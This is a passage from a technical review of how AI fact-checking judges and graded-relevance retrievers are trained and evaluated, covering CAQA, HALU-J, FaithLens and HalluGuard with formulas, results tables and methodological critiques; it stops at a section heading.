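Hu and colleagues built CAQA, a dataset of 161,174 examples, from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Afghanistan, official language, Pashto". Existing datasets pair questions with formal queries that find the answer in the graph. Running a query returns the triples that lead to the answer, so the researchers know which facts the evidence needs. They edit these triples, and ChatGPT then turns the result into a citation in ordinary prose.

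One CAQA question asks for the official languages of the politician Mohammad Najibullah's country. The answer, Pashto and Dari, depends on two facts: Najibullah was president of Afghanistan, and these are Afghanistan's official languages. For this question, the four labels would work as follows:

- Supportive: the citations contain both facts.
- Insufficient: one fact is missing. For example, the citation lists Afghanistan's languages but never connects Najibullah to the country.
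- Contradictory: another answer of the same type takes the place of the correct one, so the citations name a different language.
- Irrelevant: the citations give other facts about Najibullah that have no bearing on languages.

The latest version of the paper renames the insufficient category "partially supportive", but its prompts keep the old name. Questions that depend on a single triple have no partially supportive version, since deleting the triple would leave nothing.

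Because the edit determines the label, no model has to judge the finished text. CAQA can also spread the necessary facts over several citations, which *MiniCheck* does not do. The label is reliable only if ChatGPT expresses the triples correctly. If it omits a triple from a supportive citation, the citation becomes insufficient but is still labelled supportive. Two annotators checked 100 of ChatGPT's texts and found that 92% and 95%, respectively, stated every triple correctly.

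Replacing an answer also doesn't always create a contradiction. A person can attend two universities, so a citation that names one doesn't refute an answer that names the other. In one of the paper's examples, the answer states that George Pal directed Puppetoons, and the supposedly contradictory citation names Arnold Leibovit as the director of *The Puppetoon Movie* (1987). These are different titles, so both statements could be true.

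People also found the middle categories difficult. Three annotators labeled about 400 CAQA examples and agreed most often on supportive citations, then on irrelevant ones. They often confused partial support with irrelevance, because telling the two apart required splitting an answer into small facts and sometimes knowing the subject.

Hu and colleagues also scored a group of judges against both the automatic labels and human ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97, which shows that CAQA ranks judges much as human labels would, but not that 97% of its labels are correct.

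Partial support was the hardest category for prompted judges. GPT-4 did best, but even with examples in its prompt, its F1 score was 0.52 here, compared with 0.79 on supportive citations. Judges often accepted an incomplete citation because it shared keywords with the answer.

Fine-tuning on CAQA raised the F1 score for partial support above 0.90, but most of this skill did not carry over to real answers. A fine-tuned Vicuna-13B judge scored 0.93 overall on CAQA but only 0.38 on 215 human-labeled examples from another source, where it scored 0.24 on partial support. Further training on examples from the new source raised the overall score to 0.52 and the partial-support score to 0.36. The judge had apparently learned to recognize a deleted triple much better than the less regular gaps in real citations.

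### Four levels of relevance for search

Graded evidence is also useful for training retrievers, the models that find passages in a search system. A dense retriever turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well these match. Its training data usually marks one passage per query as relevant and treats all others as equally irrelevant. *Beyond Contrastive Learning* (2025) replaces this with synthetic passages at four levels:

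- Level 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.
- Level 2, highly relevant: the passage contains some answer, but it may be unclear or buried in other information.
- Level 1, related: the passage seems related to the query but does not answer it.
- Level 0, irrelevant: the passage has nothing to do with the query.

Llama 3.3 70B writes all four passages in one response, starting with the most relevant, so it can make each passage less relevant than the one before. If it wrote them separately, it would have no other passage to compare each one with. The prompt also includes a complete example, with four real passages that people had graded.

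For the query "what do cells do?", the level 3 passage lists the main functions of cells, including growth, metabolism and reproduction. The level 2 passage describes the functions of certain cells, such as muscle and nerve cells. The level 1 passage is about tissues and organs, and the level 0 passage is about tourism in Paris.

The prompts vary the length and difficulty of the passages. The model tended to answer the query in the first sentence of the level 3 passage, which would have made that level easy to spot, so 30% of the prompts forbid this.

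Level 2 comes closest to partial support, but it includes both passages whose answer is incomplete and passages whose answer is complete but hard to find. This difference matters little for ranking, but it can determine whether a judge should answer "not enough information" or "supported".

The usual training objective for retrievers, InfoNCE, cannot use the four levels. For each query it minimizes

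−log [exp(*s*⁺) / Σ exp(*s*)],

where *s*⁺ is the score of the one relevant passage and the sum covers the scores of all the passages. The loss falls when the relevant passage gains on the others, but there is no reward for placing a related passage above an irrelevant one.

A list-wise loss considers the scores of all the passages together. *Beyond Contrastive Learning* uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another. The idea is that confusing level 3 with level 0 should cost more than confusing it with level 2. The exact distance is unsuitable for this kind of training, so the method uses a formula for normal distributions:

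*D* = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2(*C*₁*C*₂)^½).

μ₁ and *C*₁ are the mean and covariance of the correct levels across a batch of queries, and μ₂ and *C*₂ are those of the retriever's scores. The first term compares the means, and the second compares how the values vary together. The paper prints a minus sign before the second term, apparently by mistake, since that would reward a mismatch. The levels and scores are not normally distributed, but this loss still gave better results than four other list-wise losses.

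To test the effect of grading, the researchers kept the same passages and Wasserstein loss but reduced the four levels to two, counting levels 3 and 2 as relevant and levels 1 and 0 as irrelevant. They also trained a retriever with binary labels and InfoNCE. The table shows the results in nDCG@10, which scores the first ten search results from 0 to 100 and gives the most credit for highly relevant passages near the top. The training queries came from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. The first three test sets are also based on MS MARCO, while BEIR covers 14 datasets from elsewhere.

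| Training | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | MS MARCO development set | BEIR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 45.5 | 44.8 | 20.6 | 37.1 |
| Binary labels, InfoNCE | 55.3 | 51.5 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Binary labels, Wasserstein | 48.9 | 48.7 | 22.1 | 40.5 |
| Four levels, Wasserstein | 59.6 | 59.8 | 30.2 | 43.2 |

Four levels beat two on every test set when the passages and the loss were the same. The gain was 10.7 points on TREC 2019, 11.1 on TREC 2020, 8.1 on the MS MARCO development set and 2.7 on BEIR. The average gain over all 17 datasets was 4.0 points.

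Some of the gain may come from the Wasserstein loss being a poor fit for binary labels. On the three MS MARCO test sets, binary labels worked better with InfoNCE. Compared with the better binary result on each test set, the advantage of four levels shrinks to 4.3, 8.3, 3.9 and 2.7 points. The two TREC sets also have graded relevance labels, so models score higher on them for making the distinctions that graded training teaches.

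The researchers repeated the comparison on two other base models, training one version of each on four relevance levels with the Wasserstein loss and the other on binary labels with InfoNCE. The graded version scored about 2 points higher on BEIR with both models. On the other test sets, the difference ranged from a gain of 5.2 points to a loss of 1.1.

This is good evidence that grading helps a retriever, which has to rank passages, so every distinction between levels can improve its output. But a judge has to reach a verdict, and a related passage leaves the claim as unsettled as an irrelevant one does. The scale, like ME-FEVER's levels, also doesn't distinguish passages that support a claim from passages that refute it.

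### Comparison of the schemes

The schemes use similar names for different things. "Irrelevant" evidence in CAQA can still be about the question's subject, whereas level 0 evidence in *Beyond Contrastive Learning* is about a different topic.

| Scheme | What varies | Who or what sets the label | Meaning of each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ME-FEVER | Passages added to the original evidence | FEVER's annotators for the verdict; the source or prompt for the relevance level | Completely irrelevant: another subject. Partially irrelevant: same subject, little use. Highly related: decisive or misleading. |
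| *MiniCheck*, claim to document | Sentences included in a generated article | The plan for the article, with GPT-4 as a filter | Supported: every fact has both its sentences. Unsupported: at least one fact lacks a sentence. |
| *MiniCheck*, document to claim | Sentences kept from a news article | GPT-4 | Supported: every fact follows from the text. Unsupported: at least one does not. |
| Elaraby and Maheswari | The claim | The instructions to GPT-4o | Verifiable: the document supports the claim. Unverifiable: the claim adds details. Contradictory: the claim conflicts with the document. |
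| AttrScore (Yue and colleagues) | The answer or the passage | The dataset's correct answer and the type of swap | Attributable: full support. Extrapolatory: too little information. Contradictory: conflict. |
| CAQA (Hu and colleagues) | Triples from a knowledge graph | The edit to the graph | Supportive: all facts present. Insufficient: a necessary fact missing. Contradictory: a different answer. Irrelevant: no useful fact. |
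| *Beyond Contrastive Learning* | Four passages written for one query | The prompt | 3: exact answer. 2: partial, unclear or buried answer. 1: related, no answer. 0: unrelated. |

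## How is a judge trained on graded evidence?

Training a judge requires a target output for each set of graded evidence. A verdict alone would make no use of the relevance levels, so Wang and colleagues trained HALU-J to write a critique that first sorts the evidence by level and then gives a verdict.

### The four steps of a critique

HALU-J receives a claim and a numbered list of evidence pieces in random order. It returns a small data structure with two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the verdict. The reasoning has four steps:

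1. Sort every piece into one of the three levels: completely irrelevant, partially irrelevant or highly related.
2. Group the pieces by level, starting with the least relevant.
3. Analyze the pieces. The critique briefly dismisses the completely irrelevant ones, separates anything useful in the partially irrelevant ones from the rest, and explains how each highly related piece bears on the claim.
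4. Combine the analyses and conclude that the claim is true, false or neutral.

The judge carries out all four steps in one continuous text, and the list in its prompt stays in the original order. In the Aegean Sea example, the critique first dismisses pieces 3 and 7, about an actress and a film producer. It then covers the four background paragraphs, followed by the two pieces about both seas.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the text before it, and this order puts the analysis of the most relevant evidence just before the verdict. Wang and colleagues also expected a fixed order to keep the judge from overlooking pieces of evidence, but they did not compare it with other orders. An early mistake can carry through to the verdict. If the judge sorts the decisive passage into the first, least relevant group, it will dismiss the passage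 in a sentence and reach a verdict without it.

### Writing the target critiques

GPT-4-Turbo wrote the target critiques in two calls. The prompt for the first call contained the claim, the evidence, the level of each piece of evidence, the correct label, and notes on what made each misleading paragraph misleading. The model had to stick to the label without revealing that it had received extra information. It also had to be careful with words like "mislead", because a judge in use can't know that someone wrote a passage to deceive it. The critique had to treat such a passage as closely related but confusing.

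The first critique had to state the verdict briefly, go through the evidence piece by piece and end with a summary. In the second call, GPT-4-Turbo rearranged this text under four headings, one for each relevance level and one for the conclusion, with no opening verdict. The finished target therefore reads like reasoning that leads to a verdict, although GPT-4-Turbo stated the verdict first.

The prompt for the second call includes the claim, the evidence and the first critique, but not the levels, so GPT-4-Turbo apparently had to infer each level from the wording of the first critique. If it put a piece of evidence under the wrong heading, the judge would be trained on a target with the wrong level. Wang and colleagues do not report checking for this.

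The second prompt also requires the critique to identify the relevant and irrelevant information in each partially irrelevant piece of evidence, without any change to the reasoning. This is hard to do because GPT-4-Turbo had written those paragraphs to be useless. The relevant information in the critique may therefore be invented, much as it was in HALU-J's output in the Aegean example.

### Supervised fine-tuning

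Wang and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,952 critiques of ME-FEVER evidence sets and 1,840 critiques of FEVER claims with a single piece of evidence, so that the judge could handle either one piece of evidence or several. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the single-evidence critiques directly, again with the correct label in its prompt. They reserved another 709 ME-FEVER instances for preference training. The 1,952 and 709 ME-FEVER instances add up to 2,661, two fewer than the training set contains, and the paper does not explain the difference.

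The evidence appeared in random order to reduce positional bias. Otherwise, a judge could learn, for example, that the decisive passage always comes first, and would not need to read the others.

For an input *x* and a target output *y* with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, supervised fine-tuning minimizes

−Σ log π(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the target. The sum covers only the output, so the judge learns to write critiques and not to reproduce evidence. Every token counts equally. The critique in the Aegean example has more than 200 words and states its verdict in only a few of them, so most of the training signal concerns the wording of the analysis.

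Training made 20 passes over fewer than 4,000 examples in batches of 16, or about 4,700 updates. A model could easily memorize so few examples with that much repetition. Wang and colleagues do not report how the judge performed after fewer passes.

### Direct preference optimization

Supervised fine-tuning shows the judge only good critiques, while DPO also shows it bad ones to avoid. To get examples of both, Wang and colleagues had the fine-tuned judge answer each of the 709 reserved instances 30 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. For each instance, they paired an answer that had the right verdict with one that had the wrong one.

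Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older approach first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. DPO does both jobs with a single loss:

*L* = −E log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ).

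The symbols have the following meanings:

- *x* is the prompt, which here contains the claim and its evidence set.
- *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Each is a complete critique with its verdict.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer *y*.
- π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the judge from before DPO.
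- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs in the training data.

The loss follows from the older approach in three steps. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for an answer, the best model under the penalty for moving away from the reference has probabilities

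π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the chance of someone preferring *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ is σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), a standard formula called the Bradley-Terry model. *Z*(*x*) would take a lot of computation, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction. The loss is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability.

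At the start of training, π and π₀ are equal, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss for every pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred critique and halves that of the rejected one, the value inside σ rises to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order influence the next update most.

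An instance yields no pair if the judge's 30 answers are all correct or all wrong, because a pair needs one of each. If the judge has a 90% chance of answering an instance correctly each time, it will be right all 30 times in about 4% of cases. At 99%, this rises to about 74%. DPO therefore trains the judge mainly on instances where its verdict varies, and it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. This is also why reserved instances are useful, since a judge's verdict would rarely vary on examples it had already seen 20 times.

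Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 709 instances yielded a pair, or what value of β they used. They ran DPO for three passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the peak rate in supervised fine-tuning. A large change was unlikely with so few pairs and such small steps, and accuracy on ME-FEVER rose only from 0.90 to 0.91.

The preference pairs depend only on whether each critique reaches the right verdict. A critique that sorts half the evidence wrongly but reaches the right verdict can still be the preferred answer, and the DPO loss then raises the probability of the whole text, including its mistakes. DPO therefore rewards correct sorting only to the extent that critiques with good sorting tend to reach the right verdict.

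### Critiques written to a known verdict

GPT-4-Turbo was given the verdict before it wrote each target critique, so it may have justified the verdict instead of working it out from the evidence. A judge trained on these critiques could learn to write convincing explanations without learning to reach a verdict from the evidence.

In the crudest form of this problem, a model copies references to an answer it no longer has. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, had a language model explain medical cases with the correct diagnosis in its prompt, then trained a smaller model on the explanations. The explanations often contained phrases such as "the ground truth is" followed by the disease. The smaller model wasn't given the diagnosis during testing, but it still wrote such a phrase in 33.9% of its answers, and it named the wrong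 disease in 89.1% of those. Its accuracy was 20.5% on answers without the phrase and 2.7% on answers where the phrase named the wrong disease.

Deleting the phrases from the training text almost eliminated them from the model's answers and raised overall accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. The instruction to hide the extra information should have prevented much of this kind of leak in HALU-J's critiques. But it controls only what the critiques reveal, and a critique can still be reasoned backward from a supplied answer without mentioning that the answer was supplied.

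Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of training a model on reasoning written with the correct answer already given. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 math problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. They kept only solutions with the right final answer, then trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

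On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the copy of the model trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as the original. The copy trained on solutions written toward a known answer scored 78.9%. Solutions that stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning lowered the score most. Most of the loss came from the instruction to reason toward the answer rather than from seeing the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3.

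HALU-J's target critiques have both harmful features, because GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to stick to the given label and to begin with the verdict. A second call moved the verdict to the end but was meant to leave the reasoning, which had been written after the verdict, unchanged.

However, Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the model selects an answer instead of deriving one. A judge also selects from a few options, so its accuracy may suffer little. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the objection. It compared explanations written with and without the label, for cases the model could judge correctly by itself, and found them similar in meaning. This doesn't rule out justification after the fact.

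Cases that a model could not judge correctly by itself are more worrying, as are cases where the label is wrong. Suppose the training data includes the claim about Afghanistan and the Kushan dynasty, with its doubtful neutral label. A generator that must stick to the label has to explain why a supporting passage is not enough. The critique would teach the judge a bad standard of evidence, and nothing in its wording would reveal the error.

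### Making the generator reach the verdict itself

One remedy is to withhold the label from the model that generates the training examples. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads one document and one claim. The judge writes its reasoning, then an explanation for the user, then a verdict of faithful or hallucinated. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, generated all three parts of each training example from the document and claim alone. Si and colleagues discarded any example whose verdict differed from the dataset's label.

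The documents and claims came from existing datasets, including the *MiniCheck* examples with deliberate gaps in the evidence. FaithLens therefore trains partly on evidence that supports a claim only in part, but its data has no relevance levels and no sets of mixed passages. Three filters reduced the data for supervised fine-tuning by two-thirds:

| Filter | Samples discarded | Samples left |
|---|---|---|
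| None | – | 35,554 |
| Correct label | 14,258 | 21,296 |
| Useful explanation | 4,363 | 16,933 |
| Diversity | 5,004 | 11,929 |

The first filter discarded 40% of the samples. Some of those were probably mislabeled, as the human check of the *MiniCheck* data suggests, and the Kushan example would probably have been discarded too. But the filter also discards correctly labeled claims that are too difficult for the generator, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that it can leave too many easy claims.

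A matching label is also weak evidence of sound reasoning, because a guess between two verdicts is right half the time. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes how a model may settle on an answer through a shortcut and then write a plausible rationale for it. If the answer is correct, the text alone doesn't show whether the rationale produced it. When the label is withheld, the generator can't work backward from it, but it can still work backward from its own guess.

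The second filter tests whether the explanation is useful to another model. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a single token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. Si and colleagues kept a sample only if

PPL(*y* | *d*, *c*, *r*, *e*) < PPL(*y* | *d*, *c*, *r*),

where *y* is the correct label, *d* the document, *c* the claim, *r* the generator's reasoning and *e* its explanation. The model that measures this is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the one that later becomes FaithLens. For example, if the explanation raises the probability of the right label from 0.6 to 0.8, perplexity falls from 1.67 to 1.25 and the sample stays. An explanation that simply announces the verdict could also pass, so the test does not guarantee that the explanation contains good reasons.

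The third filter is meant to preserve variety. Si and colleagues sorted the document-claim pairs into ten clusters by meaning and took the most central example from each. They then put each candidate sample into the model's prompt as a demonstration and measured the model's perplexity on the correct label of each central example. They kept a candidate if it lowered perplexity for at least five of the ten. The filter therefore selects samples that help with several kinds of material, but those samples may still resemble one another.

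### Rewarding explanations

After three passes of supervised fine-tuning, FaithLens goes through reinforcement learning on 16,714 further examples. For each one, it writes seven outputs, and each output can earn up to three points:

- one point if the verdict matches the correct label
- one point if a weaker model reaches the correct verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation
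- one point if the output follows the required format.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the seven outputs with one another. It makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, while limiting the size of each change. Suppose all seven outputs have the right verdict and format, but only four of the explanations lead the weaker model to the right answer. Those four earn 3 points and the others earn 2, so the judge still learns something about writing explanations. HALU-J's preference training can't use such a case, because each of its pairs must include an output with a wrong verdict.

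The second reward apparently works best when the reader is weak and comes from the same model as the judge. Si and colleagues normally used an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reader, and GPT-4.1 scored the quality of the resulting explanations at 90.4 out of 100. The score fell to 86.5 when they used DeepSeek-V3.2-Think instead. They attribute the drop to a strong reader's ability to find the right answer despite a bad explanation, which lets bad explanations earn points too. But the score also fell, to 88.4, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another weak reader. The reward may therefore partly measure what suits the judge's own model and not what would help a person.

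This reward has the same weakness as the perplexity filter, since a weak reader can copy a verdict that the explanation states outright. But it does depend on the explanation, whereas the correctness reward for the detector in *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) depends only on whether the verdict is right. That detector trains against a generator of hallucinated claims, which also changes over time.

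Si and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows how many points the judge lost. Macro-F1 measures the verdicts by averaging each class's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations.

| Part removed | Loss in macro-F1 | Loss in explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| All three filters | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Label filter | 2.9 | 4.4 |
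| Explanation filter | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Diversity filter | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| All reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Explanation reward only | 0.7 | 5.7 |

The label filter improved the verdicts more than any other single filter, while the explanation filter and the explanation reward mainly improved the explanations. So a judge can become much better at explaining its verdicts while its accuracy hardly changes. The paper does not report how much the results vary between training runs, so the losses of less than a point may be due to chance.

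None of these versions was trained on explanations from a generator that was given the label. The comparison therefore supports discarding samples with the wrong verdict, but it doesn't measure how much FaithLens gained from having the generator reach a verdict without the label.

### Preferring a large model's answers to a small one's

In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) also withheld the label, but they trained their judge on preferences from the start. To build their dataset, HalluClaim, they took 250,000 English web pages and removed unsafe, low-quality and repetitive text, which left 86,024 documents. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each document in one of 18 styles, such as a report, an interview or a social media post, and then wrote one claim about it. Half of the claims follow from the document, a quarter contradict it and a quarter add information that it can't confirm.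 HalluGuard treats the last two kinds as hallucinated.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, then judged every claim and justified their verdicts. The larger model's answer became the preferred one in each pair, and the smaller model's became the rejected one. This avoids the main limitation of HALU-J's pairs, which require a right and a wrong verdict from the same judge. Two answers with the same verdict can still form a pair if one has better reasoning. However, the two models' answers also differ in style, so the judge may partly learn to imitate the larger model's style.

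Bergeron and colleagues used two filters to remove unreliable pairs. They first kept the 83,020 pairs in which the larger model's verdict matched the label set when the claim was constructed. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 then each compared the two answers in a pair without knowing which was the preferred one. Bergeron and colleagues kept the 75,360 pairs for which both models chose the larger model's answer as better.

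The first filter discarded only 3.5% of the pairs, compared with 40% for the equivalent filter in FaithLens. The generators were different, but the claims in HalluClaim are probably much easier. The prompt for contradictory claims required them to be identifiable as incorrect "upon a quick read". Easy claims produce clean labels, but they give the judge few training examples in which the evidence almost supports the claim.

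People mostly agreed with the preferences. Two annotators compared the answers in 100 pairs without knowing which model had written them. They agreed with each other on 75 pairs and chose the larger model's answer in 71 of those.

The judge started from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Bergeron and colleagues trained it for a single pass over the data with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The ORPO loss has one term that makes the preferred answer more likely and another that increases its odds relative to the rejected answer. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no reference model. The training adjusted only added weights, equal to 0.81% of the model, and took 16 hours on one GPU.

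Bergeron and colleagues tested HalluGuard on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labeled datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Average over 11 datasets | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 85.9% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 84.0% |
| HalluGuard | 75.7% | 84.0% |
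| Qwen3-4B, before training | 73.8% | 83.7% |

Training raised the average score by 1.9 points, mostly because scores rose by 11.2 points on claims from Wikipedia and 8.8 on answers from search engines. The score on summaries of CNN articles fell by 3.8 points, and the score on RAGTruth, which contains answers based on retrieved documents, rose by only 0.3.

HalluGuard caught 984 of the 1,266 hallucinated claims in RAGTruth, or 77.7%. It also wrongly flagged 9.3% of the supported claims. Supported claims were far more common than hallucinated ones, so this amounted to 1,396 false alarms, or 59% of all the claims it flagged.

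Bergeron and colleagues also changed three parts of the method one at a time. Without the filter based on two other models, average balanced accuracy fell by 0.4 points, to 75.3%. It fell by 8.1 points when they told the finished judge to answer without reasoning first. This second drop shows how much the finished judge relies on reasoning when it evaluates answers, but not what the reasoning contributed during training.

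Replacing ORPO with supervised fine-tuning alone caused the largest loss, lowering the average to 48.1%. Bergeron and colleagues take this as evidence that preference training is crucial. But that score is worse than guessing and 25.7 points below the model's score before any training, so the cause may be something other than poor judgment, possibly the output format. The evaluation counts any badly formatted answer as wrong, even if its verdict is correct.

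The other two judges did not have this problem. Supervised fine-tuning alone accounted for nearly all of HALU-J's gain in accuracy on ME-FEVER. Without reinforcement learning, FaithLens kept 26.3 points of its 30.1-point gain over the untrained model.

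## Does sorting evidence by relevance make the verdict better?

HALU-J reached more accurate verdicts on mixed evidence than any model Wang and colleagues compared it with, including GPT-4o. They took this as support for their framework, in which the judge sorts the evidence before giving a verdict. But unlike the other models, HALU-J had been trained on thousands of worked examples, which also taught it the required output format and how to sort evidence. Any of these differences could have raised its score.

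### Accuracy on mixed and single evidence

The main test used the 1,238 ME-FEVER test instances. Wang and colleagues also tested HALU-J on claims with a single piece of evidence, taken from FEVER, ANLI, WANLI, HaluEval and KBQA. ANLI and WANLI are inference datasets, and people wrote the ANLI examples to fool models. HaluEval is a hallucination benchmark, and KBQA is a set of claims from answers to knowledge questions. The KBQA sample had 233 items, and the ANLI, WANLI and HaluEval samples had 1,000 each. The researchers don't report the size of the FEVER sample. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

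| Model | ME-FEVER | FEVER | ANLI | WANLI | HaluEval | KBQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALU-J | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| HALU-J before DPO | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
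| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

On ME-FEVER, HALU-J scored 8 points above GPT-4o and 13 above Mistral-7B, the model it started from. It led GPT-4o only on the two tests built from FEVER, the source of its training claims. GPT-4o led by 4 to 16 points on the other four. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how HALU-J would compare with current ones.

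The first two columns give the best evidence that training on mixed sets helped. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral scored 4 to 6 points lower on ME-FEVER than on single-evidence FEVER, while HALU-J scored 1 point higher. The extra passages apparently hurt the prompted models but not the trained one. The paper does not say whether the two tests used the same claims, so part of the difference could come from the claims.

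The same columns suggest that most of HALU-J's improvement had little to do with sorting. Training raised Mistral's score by 8 points on single-evidence FEVER, where there is nothing to sort. It raised the score by 13 points on ME-FEVER, so a rough estimate is that practice with mixed evidence added about 5 points.

### Training, format and chance

HALU-J was trained on evidence that GPT-4-Turbo wrote using the same prompts that produced the test evidence, while the other models received only instructions. A fairer comparison would have been with a copy of Mistral fine-tuned on the same claims and evidence, with only the correct verdicts as targets.

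Fine-tuning can give a judge a large lead on familiar data without teaching it a general skill. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that fine-tuned judges become classifiers for one task, overfitted to their training data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes judges fine-tuned to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. They scored at least 99.7% on data built like their training data, 41 points above GPT-4.1. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when added text moved a cue left by the dataset's construction.

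HALU-J's results on other datasets are more encouraging. It beat Mistral by 8 points on ANLI, HaluEval and KBQA, none of which it was trained on. However, it gained nothing on WANLI, and Qwen1.5, which had no such training, came within 2 points of it on ANLI.

Some of the gain may also come from formatting. Each model had to return a Python dictionary, and a reply that the evaluation code could not read counted as wrong. Llama-3-8B scored between 0.00 and 0.03 on four of the tests, although guessing among three equally common labels would be right a third of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute these scores to unreadable replies, so Llama-3-8B may also have judged better on ME-FEVER than its score of 0.63 suggests.

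HALU-J had been trained on about 3,800 examples in this format. The paper does not report how many replies were unreadable for each model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over Mistral came from better formatting. Asking for a specific format can also affect the answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking three models for JSON, a format much like a Python dictionary, changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points.

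Chance is a third possible explanation, but only for the small differences. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With 1,238 items, the margin is about 1.6 points for an accuracy of 0.91 and 1.7 points for 0.90. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends statistics of this kind for language model evaluations in general. To compare two models, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula

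SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

which treats the two sets of answers as independent. HALU-J's lead over GPT-4o is then 8 points with a margin of 2.6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gain from DPO is 1 point with a margin of 2.3, so the experiment does not establish that DPO improved accuracy. The gain on ANLI, also 1 point, is even less certain because that test had fewer items.

A paired comparison could be more precise, because both versions of HALU-J judged the same claims. McNemar's test uses only the claims that one version got right and the other got wrong. A 1-point gain on ME-FEVER is about 12 claims. DPO could have produced that gain by correcting 16 verdicts and making 4 others wrong, or by correcting 31 and making 19 wrong. If DPO had no real effect, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 1% in the first case and about 12% in the second.

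Wang and colleagues do not report these counts. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports them for a judge that checks statements against contracts. One of the paper's training methods corrected 166 of 2,091 verdicts and made 62 correct ones wrong, a difference far too large to be chance.

### How well HALU-J sorts

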